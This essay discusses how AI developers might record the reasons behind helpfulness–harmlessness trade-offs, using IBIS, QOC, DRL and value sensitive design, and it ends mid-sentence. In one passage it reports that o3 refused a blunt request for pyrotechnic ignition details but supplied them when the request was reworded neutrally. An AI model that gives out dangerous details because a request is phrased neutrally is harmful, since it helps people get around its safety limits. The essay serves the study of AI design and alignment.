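# Recording the reasons behind AI value trade-offs with design rationale methods

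## What does it mean to record the reasons for a value trade-off?

A design rationale records why designers made something the way they did and which options they rejected. Planners, engineers and software designers have kept such records since the 1970s, sometimes in formal notations such as IBIS (Issue-Based Information System) and QOC (Questions, Options and Criteria). In value sensitive design, a related tradition, designers account for the values of everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it. AI developers need such records too, because when they train a language model they have to settle conflicts between values, such as giving people full help and keeping them from harm. These decisions shape how the model behaves, but often only the people who took part remember the reasons, if anyone does.

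### The medicine case

An adult asks an AI assistant for the usual dose of a prescription medicine, the maximum dose, how the dose changes with body weight, and what happens above the maximum. The person gives no reason. They may be looking after a parent just home from hospital, studying nursing, or planning an overdose, and the assistant has only the request to judge by.

It can answer in full, decline, or answer with limits, for instance by giving the dose range on the package leaflet and suggesting a call to a pharmacist, but leaving out the effects of larger doses.

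Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the person who asked. Harmlessness is how well it avoids contributing to injury, to that person or anyone else. A value trade-off is a decision that gives up some of one value to get more of another. The limited answer is an example, because it leaves out some detail the carer could use in order to give less help to the person planning an overdose. Declining to answer is even less helpful, and it is not always safer, because a carer who gets no answer may guess.

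OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists both empowering users and preventing serious harm among the company's goals and acknowledges that these goals can conflict. Several of its rules bear on the medicine request. On medical questions, the assistant should inform people but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without detailed instructions or calculations that could add to the risk. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, it should typically assume good intentions and comply, and it must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Adjusting a dose for body weight is a calculation, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI had this kind in mind in its rule against detailed calculations,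 which it illustrates with a recipe for methamphetamine.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, measured how models handle requests of this kind. They assembled 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, and ran twenty language models on them. A grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, but gave 0 to any response it judged unsafe. On the ambiguous prompts, the models averaged 0.48, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because a language model wrote the prompts and another, which was also one of the twenty tested, graded the responses.

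Their finding about limited answers matters more for the medicine case. Responses that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were often unsafe. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. "Answer with limits" therefore covers at least two designs: general remarks about what too much of the medicine does, or practical help with checking a prescription against its leaflet. A developer who chose one of these but wrote down only "limited answer" would leave part of the decision unrecorded.

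### Preference training and specifications

Developers settle much of the trade-off through preference training. In the basic version, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a response a number predicting how much people would prefer it. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A rater who prefers the limited answer about the medicine pushes the scores slightly towards caution, but the comparison doesn't record whether the rater was thinking of overdoses or just found the full answer too long. Some developers score helpfulness and safety separately and combine the scores with a formula, which doesn't record reasons either.

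A specification is a written statement of how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. It consists mostly of instructions to the model and short examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI ranks the instructions by authority, so a hard safety rule outranks a user's request. Separate blocks of commentary explain the rules without instructing the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that when Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles in January 2026, a spokesperson said models need to understand why the company wants certain behavior, not just what that behavior is.

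People are the main audience of the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the document as a target that staff and outsiders can read and debate, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: its models should serve what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care in their work. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that few people would object to any of the five and that they are "frequently in conflict".

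Even with written rules, people still make judgment calls without recording their reasons. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the difference between language models' stated and revealed preferences, cites an observation by Buyl and colleagues that specifications often contain contradictions and ambiguous trade-offs, so the people who rank responses must use considerable discretion. Two raters using the same specification could rank the three answers about the medicine differently, and each could point to a rule that supports their ranking.

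### Three things called "the reason"

Three things can correctly explain why an assistant gave the limited answer: the developers' rationale, the rule, and the model's reasoning. The rationale is the set of considerations that led the developers to settle the conflict as they did, together with the alternatives they rejected. The rule is what they decided, for example "give label information, omit the effects of larger doses". The model's reasoning is the process of applying the rule to one request, and many current models write some of it out as a chain of thought before they answer.

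A change in OpenAI's safety training contains all three. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company stopped training its models to either comply or refuse. The rationale starts with a failure by o3, a model trained under the older policy. When a user asked in neutral words how to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full technical details, but it refused a blunter request for the same details. This training had taught models to react to the apparent intent of the question and give too little weight to the content of the answer. It also forced the policy's writers to choose between refusing whole subjects, such as virology, and leaving a gap for misuse. The researchers add that a strict boundary had suited early models such as GPT-4 in 2023, and that newer models could handle finer distinctions.

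The rule that followed uses a different kind of standard, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. A response now counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may answer harmless requests directly, give high-level guidance on subjects the policy restricts but does not forbid, or refuse and offer an alternative.

The model's reasoning is narrower than either. On the blunter pyrotechnics request, o3 wrote in its chain of thought, "Under policy we must refuse. So we refuse." On the neutral version, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on the new approach, noted that the user seemed to want highly actionable instructions on explosives and declined to give the specifications. Both models connected a request to a policy, but neither wrote anything about why OpenAI had set the policy's limit there.

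The training method explains this. In one stage, Yuan and colleagues gave a model the text of the safety policy along with a request, recorded its reasoning and answer, and then trained on both with the policy text removed from the request. The model learns to reason from the policy. If the policy contains no rationale, the model has none to learn, and any explanation it offers for the policy is a reconstruction. A developer could keep every chain of thought its models produced and still have no record of why it chose the rule.

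### What a record of the rationale is for

Suppose developers settle the medicine case with the limited answer. OpenAI's published goals and risks suggest at least three possible reasons for such a rule. The model might get the numbers wrong, and OpenAI gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error. Someone might use correct numbers to hurt themselves. Or the developers might fear lawsuits, and OpenAI names protection from legal and reputational harm as a goal in its own right. The rule would be worded the same for any of these reasons, but what the developers should do with it later depends on which one they had.

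The most obvious use of recorded reasons is in revising guidance. If a new model makes far fewer dosage errors, the first reason no longer applies, but the danger of overdose remains. OpenAI has already removed guidance because its reason no longer applied. Its specification advised earlier models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI explains that later models learned to do this in training, so the advice was no longer needed. Without a recorded reason, an editor could not have known whether the instruction was safe to delete.

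The reasons for a limit also matter in new cases, such as when someone asks for the dose of the same medicine for a dog. If the developers were worried about errors, the limit is at least as justified here, because the model may know less about veterinary doses. If they were worried about overdoses, most of the argument for the limit no longer applies. OpenAI compares its specification to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation, and intends the statement of goals at the front of the document to help when a rule is ambiguous.

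A record also gives critics a stated reason to challenge. A pharmacist who thinks the rule endangers carers might show that the withheld facts are on every package leaflet. That is good evidence against the rule if it is meant to prevent overdoses, but has little bearing if it is meant to prevent errors. Without a recorded rationale, the developer can answer the objection by giving a different reason for the rule. Records also help staff inside a company. OpenAI reports that agreement was often possible once people wrote the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete, though this is the company's account of its own process and doesn't include a measure of how often that happened.

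The last use of a record is to help pass the decision on to other people. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and nobody can hold all of the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. When people leave, their successors inherit the rule about the medicine. Unless someone wrote down the argument for it, they must either trust the rule or have the argument again.

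### Wicked problems

A record of reasons would matter less if developers could check whether a trade-off was settled correctly, as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing what its author was thinking. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that social policy problems allow no such check. They called these problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science and engineering. In a society whose members hold different values, they wrote, there is no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, and a policy cannot be meaningfully correct or false.

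They listed ten marks of a wicked problem, and the medicine case has most of them. It has no definitive formulation, because one can describe it as a problem of overdoses, of access to medical knowledge or of unreliable models, and each description already favors an answer. Nobody can list all the possible responses. The problem is also a symptom of others, such as the difficulty of reaching a pharmacist at night. The work is never finished, so developers stop when they run out of time or judge the result good enough. Developers also answer for the consequences of their decisions, while scientists usually don't have to answer for a mistaken hypothesis.

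The lack of a test is the mark that matters most for record-keeping. A developer can use a benchmark such as *OpenSafeIntent* to check whether a response broke a given safety standard, but not whether the standard strikes the right balance between the carer and the person at risk.

Two marks of a wicked problem fit AI value trade-offs less well. Rittel and Webber held that every attempt at a wicked problem is a one-shot operation, such as building a motorway, which planners cannot undo. A developer can retrain a model or amend a specification within months, although nobody can undo an overdose in the meantime. They also held that each wicked problem is essentially unique, but models receive many requests much like the one about the medicine. Both differences favor keeping records, since a developer who will face the same decision again can learn from the last one.

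Writers on AI have reached similar views. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) considers whether its problems are wicked and finds that those involving human values are the best candidates, because they have no stopping rule and no test for a solution. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as an iterative process that is highly sensitive to context and that simple objectives cannot capture. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and calls the whole endeavor misguided, partly because it assumes that human values are stable and identifiable. One can accept that values are unstable without accepting his conclusion. The assistant still has to respond to the request about the medicine, and if values shift, the developers have more need to know which values an old rule served.

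More capable models will not remove the difficulty either. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but says of ethics that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." In the medicine case, a better model might help with factual questions, such as how much a full answer adds to what the leaflet already contains. But no amount of data can settle how much inconvenience to carers is acceptable to prevent one overdose, because that is a question of value. *Ten Hard Problems* treats separating facts from values as a condition of progress on wicked problems. The distinction is also a reason to record the two separately, because new evidence can overturn a factual ground without changing the value judgment.

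When nobody can test the answer, later readers can still examine the argument that led to it, if someone recorded that argument. To preserve such arguments, Rittel and Werner Kunz devised IBIS, a notation for writing down the issues in such a dispute, the positions people take on them, and the arguments for and against each position.

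## How do IBIS and QOC record a decision and its reasons?

IBIS and QOC both break a discussion into short pieces of text and join them with labeled links, so a reader can see which reason belongs to which proposal. Rittel and Kunz devised IBIS for disputes over planning and public policy. Researchers who studied the design of computer interfaces developed QOC almost twenty years later. QOC suits designers comparing several proposals, whereas IBIS suits people still arguing about what the problem is.

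### IBIS

IBIS is a method for structuring a discussion. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, describe its central activity as deliberation, or weighing the pros and cons of different answers to a question. The question is called an issue, and each proposed answer is a position. Positions on the same issue may exclude one another. An argument is a statement for or against a position. People resolve an issue by deciding which positions to accept and reject.

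gIBIS, a computer version of IBIS that Conklin and Begeman presented in 1988, allows only nine kinds of link between these pieces, which Stumpf (1997) sets out in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*. A position responds to an issue. An argument supports a position or objects to it. Any piece can generalize or specialize another piece of the same type, so a broad issue can have narrower ones beneath it. An issue can question any other piece, and any piece can suggest a new issue. When people conclude that they have been asking the wrong question, a new issue replaces the old one. The ninth link, "other", attaches other material, such as procedures or program code.

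Stumpf tried the notation on a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks set about building in 1974. Brooks had written down his reasons for the house's features. The house had no central air conditioning, so he wanted to use the sea breeze. In Stumpf's drawing, the issue of how to exploit the breeze has a narrower issue beneath it, how to keep the house open to the breeze. One position on the narrower issue is to use casement windows, which swing open on hinges. The two arguments for these windows are that they open wide and that they scoop in the breeze. After the house was finished, Brooks realized that salt spray could corrode the steel mechanisms that open the windows. Stumpf drew this as a new issue, how to deal with corrosion, and a new position, to avoid steel mechanisms.

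IBIS has no separate element for criteria, the standards for judging every option. People can still appeal to a criterion, but, as Stumpf notes, it stays implicit in their arguments. The IBIS drawing therefore has no element for what Brooks wanted from the house as a whole. He cared little about low maintenance at first and much more after the trouble with the windows, but the drawing doesn't show low maintenance.

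Lee (1990), in *Sibyl*, showed why this matters with the example of a team choosing a programming language. One argument for Lisp is that an extension called CLOS provides an object system. An argument for C is that "C has C++". Only a reader who already knows the languages can tell that both arguments are about whether programmers can organize their code into objects.

Now suppose that a developer's staff discuss the medicine request from the previous section. An IBIS record of an imaginary discussion might look like this:

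| Label | Type | Text | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Issue | Should the assistant answer the request? | |
| P1 | Position | Yes, in full | responds to I1 |
| A1 | Argument | A carer needs the doses to give the medicine correctly | supports P1 |
| A2 | Argument | Someone planning an overdose could use the effects of larger doses | objects to P1 |
| P2 | Position | No | responds to I1 |
| A3 | Argument | A model that gives no numbers cannot give a wrong one | supports P2 |
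| A4 | Argument | A carer who gets no answer may guess | objects to P2 |
| I2 | Issue | What should the answer contain? | replaces I1, suggested by A4 |
| P3 | Position | General remarks on the danger of taking too much | responds to I2 |
| A5 | Argument | General remarks do not help a carer measure a dose | objects to P3 |
| P4 | Position | The leaflet's doses and help with checking the prescription against them, without the effects of larger doses | responds to I2 |
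| A6 | Argument | The carer can finish the task | supports P4 |
| A7 | Argument | Someone at risk could misuse the maximum dose too | objects to P4 |
| I3 | Issue | Are the effects of larger doses already on the leaflet? | questions A2 |

The discussion changes direction when the staff move from asking whether to answer to asking what the answer should include. OpenAI made a similar change when it stopped training models to either comply or refuse. A later reader can see from the table that the staff dropped the first question, and that their worry about carers who guess led them to the second.

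The same reader can't tell which position people agreed on. Fischer and colleagues count the resolution of an issue among the basic ideas of IBIS, but Stumpf finds no definitive way to show agreement in the notation. She suggests that this may be because IBIS has no criteria for judging whether a position is good enough to commit to. Later toolmakers added an element for decisions. *From gIBIS to MEMETIC* (2006) describes Compendium, a mapping program that has this element as well as those of IBIS and QOC. With it, the staff could attach a decision to the leaflet answer.

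IBIS also makes it hard to dispute an argument. Under the rules Stumpf gives, arguments attach only to positions, so a pharmacist who thinks the objection about overdoses is mistaken has to raise an issue that questions it, as in the last row of the table, or argue for a rival position. Not all writers on IBIS apply this rule. Lee's (1989) *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment* gives an example from gIBIS in which one argument objects directly to another.

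Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, pointed out that IBIS omits questions that need no deliberation, although their answers can decide the disputed ones. The question about the leaflet is an example, since anyone can answer it by reading the leaflet. McCall also objected that IBIS has no link to show that resolving one issue depends on resolving another. If the leaflet already describes the effects of larger doses, the case for leaving them out is much weaker, but "questions A2" doesn't show that the whole decision may depend on it.

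McCall's own version, Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), counts every design question as an issue, whether or not anyone debates it. It replaces the various links between issues with a single relation called "serves". One issue serves another if resolving the first influences how people resolve the second. In PHI, the question about the leaflet would serve the question of what the answer should contain. The issues form a rough hierarchy under one main issue, which is easier to read than an IBIS network but no longer shows that one question replaced another.

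### QOC

Allan MacLean, Richard Young, Victoria Bellotti and Thomas Moran developed QOC as part of a method called design space analysis. A design space is the set of alternatives around a finished product, including those its designers rejected. According to *Design Space Analysis*, Naver Labs Europe's account of the project, a finished product reflects its designers' decisions but doesn't preserve the thinking behind them. The project therefore treated the whole design space, not just the product, as the output of design.

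A question in QOC identifies a key choice in the design, and options are possible answers to it. Designers compare the options using criteria, which are the properties they want. A link between an option and a criterion is an assessment. A solid line means the option does relatively well on the criterion, and a dotted line means it does relatively badly. Designers can back an assessment with an argument, which may refer to data, an established theory, or what Stumpf calls an ad hoc theory, one they made up for the purpose. An option can raise a further question, with its own options and criteria. A box around an option marks it as the designers' choice.

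Stumpf explains that an assessment rates an option relative to the others under the same question, not on an absolute scale. So if the designers add or remove an option, they may have to redraw lines for options that haven't changed.

The medicine case has four options, which the staff could judge by three criteria. A plus sign stands for a solid line and a minus sign for a dotted one.

**Question: How should the assistant answer a request for doses that comes without a reason?**

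| Option | The carer can give the medicine correctly | The answer gives little help with an overdose | The model has little chance to state a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | + | − | − |
| General remarks | − | − | + |
| Leaflet answer **[boxed]** | + | + | − |
| No answer | − | + | + |

The arguments behind these signs vary in quality. The minus for general remarks in the overdose column rests on data from Uppaal and colleagues, who found that such responses were often unsafe. The minus for giving no answer in the carer column rests on an ad hoc theory that a carer who gets no answer may guess. This is plausible, but the staff in this example have not tested it. The plus for the leaflet answer in the overdose column depends on a comparison with the full answer, since a person at risk could still misuse the maximum dose.

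Choosing the leaflet answer raises a second question about what the assistant should do about body weight. It could repeat the weight bands on the leaflet, calculate a dose, or send the person to a pharmacist. The staff might narrow the third criterion to "few arithmetic errors". They might then box the weight-band option, because the model would not have to calculate anything and the carer would still get an answer at night. A full diagram would link this second question to the leaflet answer.

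QOC users can still choose criteria badly. In Stumpf's QOC drawing of the beach house, one criterion for the windows is "Subject to steel corrosion". That is a fact about one kind of window, and an IBIS user would have called it an argument. The criterion behind it is probably low maintenance, which Brooks could also have applied to the deck and the walls. Her drawing also gives casement windows as the only option for keeping the house open to the breeze, so there is nothing to compare them with. Stumpf was working from Brooks's notes, in which he had justified his choices without listing the alternatives.

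### What each notation keeps

The inventors of QOC called a QOC diagram "a condensation of an IBIS-encoded history", according to AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, a summary of their 1991 paper. In their view, IBIS arguments may be less coherent because people write them down during a discussion, whereas designers can work out QOC criteria afterwards, with time to reflect.

Condensing the medicine case into a QOC table removes the original yes-or-no question and the reason the staff gave it up. It also removes the open question about the leaflet, unless someone remembers to include it in an argument attached to an assessment. A new staff member who read only the table might propose returning to a simple choice between answering and refusing, without knowing that colleagues had already tried it.

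But the QOC table also records an objection that the discussion missed, which is that the leaflet answer could lead to a wrong dose. In the IBIS record, that risk comes up only once, as an argument for giving no answer, although the leaflet answer contains numbers too. The staff had to fill in every cell of the QOC table, so they had to assess the leaflet answer on this risk, and they gave it a minus. Stumpf describes the difference between the methods as one of search. IBIS encourages people to follow one line of thought in depth, while QOC encourages them to set out the alternatives first and then judge them.

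QOC is also easier to revise. If a new model makes far fewer dosage errors, the staff can change the minus signs in the last column for the full answer and the leaflet answer. The leaflet answer then does well on all three criteria and the full answer still does badly on overdoses, so the decision stands. If a pharmacist shows that the effects of larger doses are on every leaflet, the staff have to reconsider the full answer's minus in the overdose column, which puts the decision in doubt. With the IBIS record, they would have to read every argument to find the ones that rested on the old facts. The staff still have to do this re-evaluation themselves, and Stumpf cites a study in which designers who used QOC did not re-evaluate their options when the criteria changed.

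The strongest record would contain both an IBIS network from the discussion and a QOC table made from it afterwards. Users can make both in the program Compendium. But two records take more work than one, and they can become inconsistent if people update only the table.

### Decision Representation Language

Lee designed Decision Representation Language (DRL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because gIBIS lacked criteria. A DRL record starts with a decision problem, the alternatives, and the goals that an ideal alternative would satisfy. Goals serve the same purpose as criteria in QOC, but they can have subgoals, and each is assigned an importance. The link between an alternative and a goal is a claim that the alternative achieves the goal. People argue about that claim by adding claims that support or deny it. Lee's program, Sibyl, displayed the results in a table with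 the alternatives down the side and the goals along the top. Each cell showed how well an alternative met a goal (high, medium or low), or that the matter was unresolved.

In DRL every link is itself a claim, so people can dispute the link without disputing what it joins. A pharmacist could agree that some users are at risk and that the leaflet answer leaves out the effects of larger doses, but deny that leaving them out prevents overdoses. Lee observed that a gIBIS user cannot express this kind of disagreement. Explicit goals also make it easier to change one's mind. If the staff decide that a goal no longer matters, they can set its importance to zero, and all the claims that depend on it stop counting.

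Stumpf considered DRL seriously flawed because it has only positive links between alternatives and goals. She asked whether a missing link means that the alternative fails to achieve the goal or that it does active harm. Lee's design partly answers this, because the program links each new alternative to every goal and marks the links as unevaluated, so a link is never missing. The rest of her objection holds, because a cell marked "low" could mean either that giving no answer does nothing for the carer or that it leads the carer to guess and get the dose wrong. A developer needs to distinguish these when deciding when an assistant should refuse.

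### Weighted versions of QOC and IBIS

All four options in the medicine table have at least one plus, but the leaflet answer and no answer have two each, so counting pluses can't decide between those two. Stumpf says that the original QOC "does not yield choices by adding up assessments" and gives designers a basis for discussing trade-offs. The staff boxed the leaflet answer because they cared more about the carer than about the risk of a wrong dose, but the table doesn't record that judgment.

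Some recent work on AI uses the name QOC for a procedure that does add up assessments. In Jansen and Pehlke's *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), each criterion has a weight, each option has a score on each criterion, and the best option is normally the one with the highest weighted sum:

total for an option = Σ (weight of criterion × option's score on that criterion)

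In the medicine case, changing the weights can change the recommendation. Suppose the staff score the leaflet answer 7 for helping the carer, 6 for preventing overdoses and 5 for avoiding errors, and score refusing 1, 10 and 10. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the leaflet answer gets 35 + 18 + 10 = 63 and refusing gets 5 + 30 + 20 = 55. If the staff swap the first two weights, the leaflet answer gets 61 and refusing gets 73. The scores and the facts behind them are the same, but the recommendation changes from answering to refusing because the staff now care more about preventing overdoses than about helping carers.

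Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trained five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of downloadable language models, to write out this procedure before they answer, and tested them on 100 decision questions. The smallest model did all the arithmetic correctly on 2 questions and the largest on 95. This is evidence that a large model's recommendation follows from the numbers it has written down, but the test doesn't show that those numbers were sensible. The procedure also has no step in which the model records why it gave one criterion more weight than another, so a developer who kept these outputs would have no record of those reasons.

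IBIS also has numerical versions. *Comparing and integrating argumentation-based with matrix-based decision support* notes that most IBIS tools leave the final evaluation to their users, and presents QuAD, a framework that gives every answer and argument a numerical base score. But a QuAD graph can have only one issue, and only arguments can point to other arguments. The staff's discussion would not fit, because it contains an issue that replaced another and an issue that questions an argument. Those parts of the record explain how the staff came to change their question.

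### Criteria that stand for values

Designers can use a value as a criterion in QOC or a goal in DRL, as they did in the medicine case. "The answer gives little help with an overdose" is a narrow form of harmlessness. Stumpf notes that QOC users can name global criteria, but these are usually abstract and users refine them for each question. This refinement is itself a decision, because harmlessness could equally have become "the person at risk finds out where to get help", and general remarks might have done better than the leaflet answer on that criterion. QOC has no standard way to record why the staff chose one version over the other. Value sensitive design has a tool for this step, the values hierarchy, which links a value to concrete requirements.

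IBIS and QOC have no element for recording who holds a value. The carer and the person at risk took no part in the staff's discussion, and the criteria are the staff's guesses about what matters to them. Sibyl could sort claims by the person who entered them, but that would identify only the staff member who spoke up for carers. Lee's DRL lets people save viewpoints, which can hold the same goals with different weights, so a team could keep one for carers and another for doctors who treat overdoses. Lee had not yet worked out how to merge viewpoints.

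Jansen and Pehlke describe a more recent version of QOC in which separate language-model agents represent the different stakeholders in a decision. The agents propose options and criteria, which the system merges into a common list before weighting and scoring begin. Comparing the agents' evaluations can reveal disagreement over how much a criterion matters. This method would at least connect each weight to a stakeholder. But an agent that represents carers gives a model's estimate of what carers want, so a developer who relied on it would be recording opinions that no carer had expressed.

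The original QOC has no weights for ranking criteria by importance, and a weight alone would not explain the ranking. DRL does better because it lets people argue about the importance of a goal and keep those arguments in the record. For example, a staff member might claim that overdoses should count for more because a death is irreversible, and a colleague could deny that this justifies such a large difference. Lee also recognized that satisfying one goal can make another harder to satisfy, as happens in any value trade-off, but he left open how such conflicts should affect the evaluation of the alternatives.

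The staff might conclude that the carer's access to information is neither more important than a stranger's safety, nor less important, nor equally important. Philosophers call such values incomparable. A weighted sum can't express this conclusion, because one total must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. In the original QOC, the staff can leave the criteria unranked, but the box around the chosen option looks the same whether they found a good reason to prefer it or just had to pick one.

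IBIS handles this case better than the other two notations because an issue can be about anything, including how to run the discussion. The staff can write down "How much inconvenience to carers is acceptable to prevent one overdose?", add the positions people took, and leave the issue open. They can also add "Who should decide this?" That question seems to fit Rittel's view, reported by Fischer and colleagues, that designers who settle a disagreement are making a partly political judgment. If he was right, a numerical total can't replace that judgment, and a later reader needs to know who made it. IBIS and QOC records include that information only if someone thought to add it.

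## What does value sensitive design add to the record?

An IBIS or QOC record can leave out the people whose interests a criterion represents. Designers who use value sensitive design identify those people as one of their first tasks. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed the approach since the mid-1990s, and designers have applied it to web browsers, heart implants and city planning. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value broadly as what a person or group considers important in life, which can include morning tea, but it concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy, autonomy and human welfare.

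### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation, which produce different documents.

A conceptual investigation is mostly reading and reasoning. The designers list the stakeholders, whom Friedman and colleagues divide into two groups. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Patients are indirect stakeholders in computerized medical records, and designers have often paid them too little attention while thinking about doctors, hospitals and insurers. In the medicine case, the carer and the person planning an overdose are both direct stakeholders, because either could type the request. The parent who will take the medicine is an indirect stakeholder. The staff's QOC table has a criterion about the carer but none about the parent, who might not want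 a relative to discuss the prescription with a chatbot.

The designers then write down how the system could benefit or harm each group, and which value is at stake. They can't do this for everybody, since almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to groups that the system affects strongly and to large groups that it affects somewhat. A later work, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), adds that the reasons for leaving a group out can be as important as the reasons for including one.

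Conceptual investigations also produce working definitions. For a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, Friedman's team defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used this definition in a technical investigation, which examines the technology itself, to judge how well two web browsers had supported informed consent from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and gave users no information about a particular cookie's possible harms and benefits.

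The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser with a sidebar that listed each cookie as a website set it. Users could click on an entry to manage that cookie. In an empirical investigation, trials of the design led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who must approve every trivial cookie may stop paying attention before an important one comes along, or accept everything by rote. An engineer who later wonders why the browser has a sidebar instead of a prompt for each cookie can find the reason in that criterion.

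Empirical investigations also provide evidence of what people care about. In another project, researchers tested large screens that gave office workers a live view of a public plaza. They surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 30 more. More women than men were worried about privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images. The researchers also wrote a 36-page manual of categories for sorting the answers, so later readers can check what counted as a privacy concern.

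Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once in interviews. They imagine an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. When first asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, she says she may have a new friend she would like to keep to herself. A developer who asks carers why they want the full answer about the medicine might learn that some of them have given a double dose by mistake and need to know what will happen. The staff never considered this in their discussion, and it is a good argument for including the effects of larger doses.

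### The values hierarchy

A value such as harmlessness is too abstract for a designer to build from. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes two steps that make it more definite. Conceptualization clarifies what the value means, largely independently of context. Specification translates it into norms and requirements for a particular design.

How a team defines a value already affects the design. If privacy in a health app means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users choose what to share and a database that records their choices. Privacy can also mean that information goes only where people find it appropriate, for example to a doctor but not an employer. The designers then have to establish these rules beforehand and build them into the app.

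Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for specification. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can work downward by specifying each value. They can also start from a requirement and ask what they want it for the sake of, which leads up to a norm and then to a value. For the leaflet answer, the hierarchy might look like this, with the top level on the left:

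| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The carer can give the medicine correctly | State the doses on the leaflet and help the carer check the prescription against them |
| Harmlessness | The answer gives little help with an overdose | Leave out the effects of larger doses |
| Harmlessness | The answer rarely contains a wrong dose | Repeat the leaflet's weight bands instead of calculating a dose |

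The staff make a value judgment at every step. They chose two values and left out autonomy, which Friedman and colleagues define as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. Including it would strengthen the case for giving an adult a full answer. They also kept to a definition of harmlessness narrower than actively reducing injury.

At the next step, the norm allows "little help" with an overdose. If the staff had written "no help", the assistant couldn't state the maximum dose. The last step seems to depend more on facts, because the staff need to know whether leaving out the effects of larger doses prevents overdoses. They also have to judge how strong the evidence must be before they withhold this information from a carer who has given a double dose.

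Van de Poel lists four things that stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how important it is compared with others, how to define it, and how to specify it. The hierarchy has a place for all of these except relative importance. Each row links a value to a requirement separately from the other rows, so the table doesn't show that the second requirement makes the answer less helpful to some carers. A developer who kept only this table would have a reason for every feature but no record of the trade-off.

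He treats conflicts between values as a separate problem and describes four strategies for handling them. Designers can put the values on a common scale and seek the best total, set a minimum for each value, specify a value differently, or invent a new option that avoids the conflict. Suppose the staff replace the overdose norm with the other version of harmlessness they could have used in QOC, which requires that a person at risk finds out where to get help. The assistant could then give the full answer and add a crisis line number, and the carer would lose nothing. But a critic could fairly object that the staff resolved the conflict by weakening harmlessness. To assess that objection, a later reader would need both the original norm and the new one.

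Working upward is useful when nobody has written down the reason for an old rule, but it can give the wrong answer. New staff could trace the leaflet answer up to fear of overdoses, errors or lawsuits, but they would only be guessing which one their predecessors had in mind. Recording the steps as people take them is safer. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes a workshop with van de Poel on this problem, where a participant suggested a living online document in which more and more people could add their translations of values into requirements.

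### UrbanSim

UrbanSim is a computer simulation of how a city region might develop over 20 to 30 years under different policies, such as building a railway or limiting where the city can expand. Its developers wanted to help planners and citizens compare these policies. They applied value sensitive design to a subject people strongly disagree about. Two parts of their documentation are relevant to AI developers.

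In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn separate the values that the team built into the simulation (fairness, accountability and democracy) from those that only some stakeholders hold, such as affordable housing, property rights, open space and short commutes. The team decided not to favor or rule out any of the stakeholder values in advance.

This commitment affected the software. Some residents cared a great deal about being able to walk around their neighborhood, but simulating walking requires a much finer map than simulating car traffic. The team accepted the extra difficulty because fairness meant not privileging one way of traveling over another, and democracy meant answering questions that mattered to many stakeholders. This is a full design rationale because it connects a difficult technical choice to named values and to the people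 who hold them.

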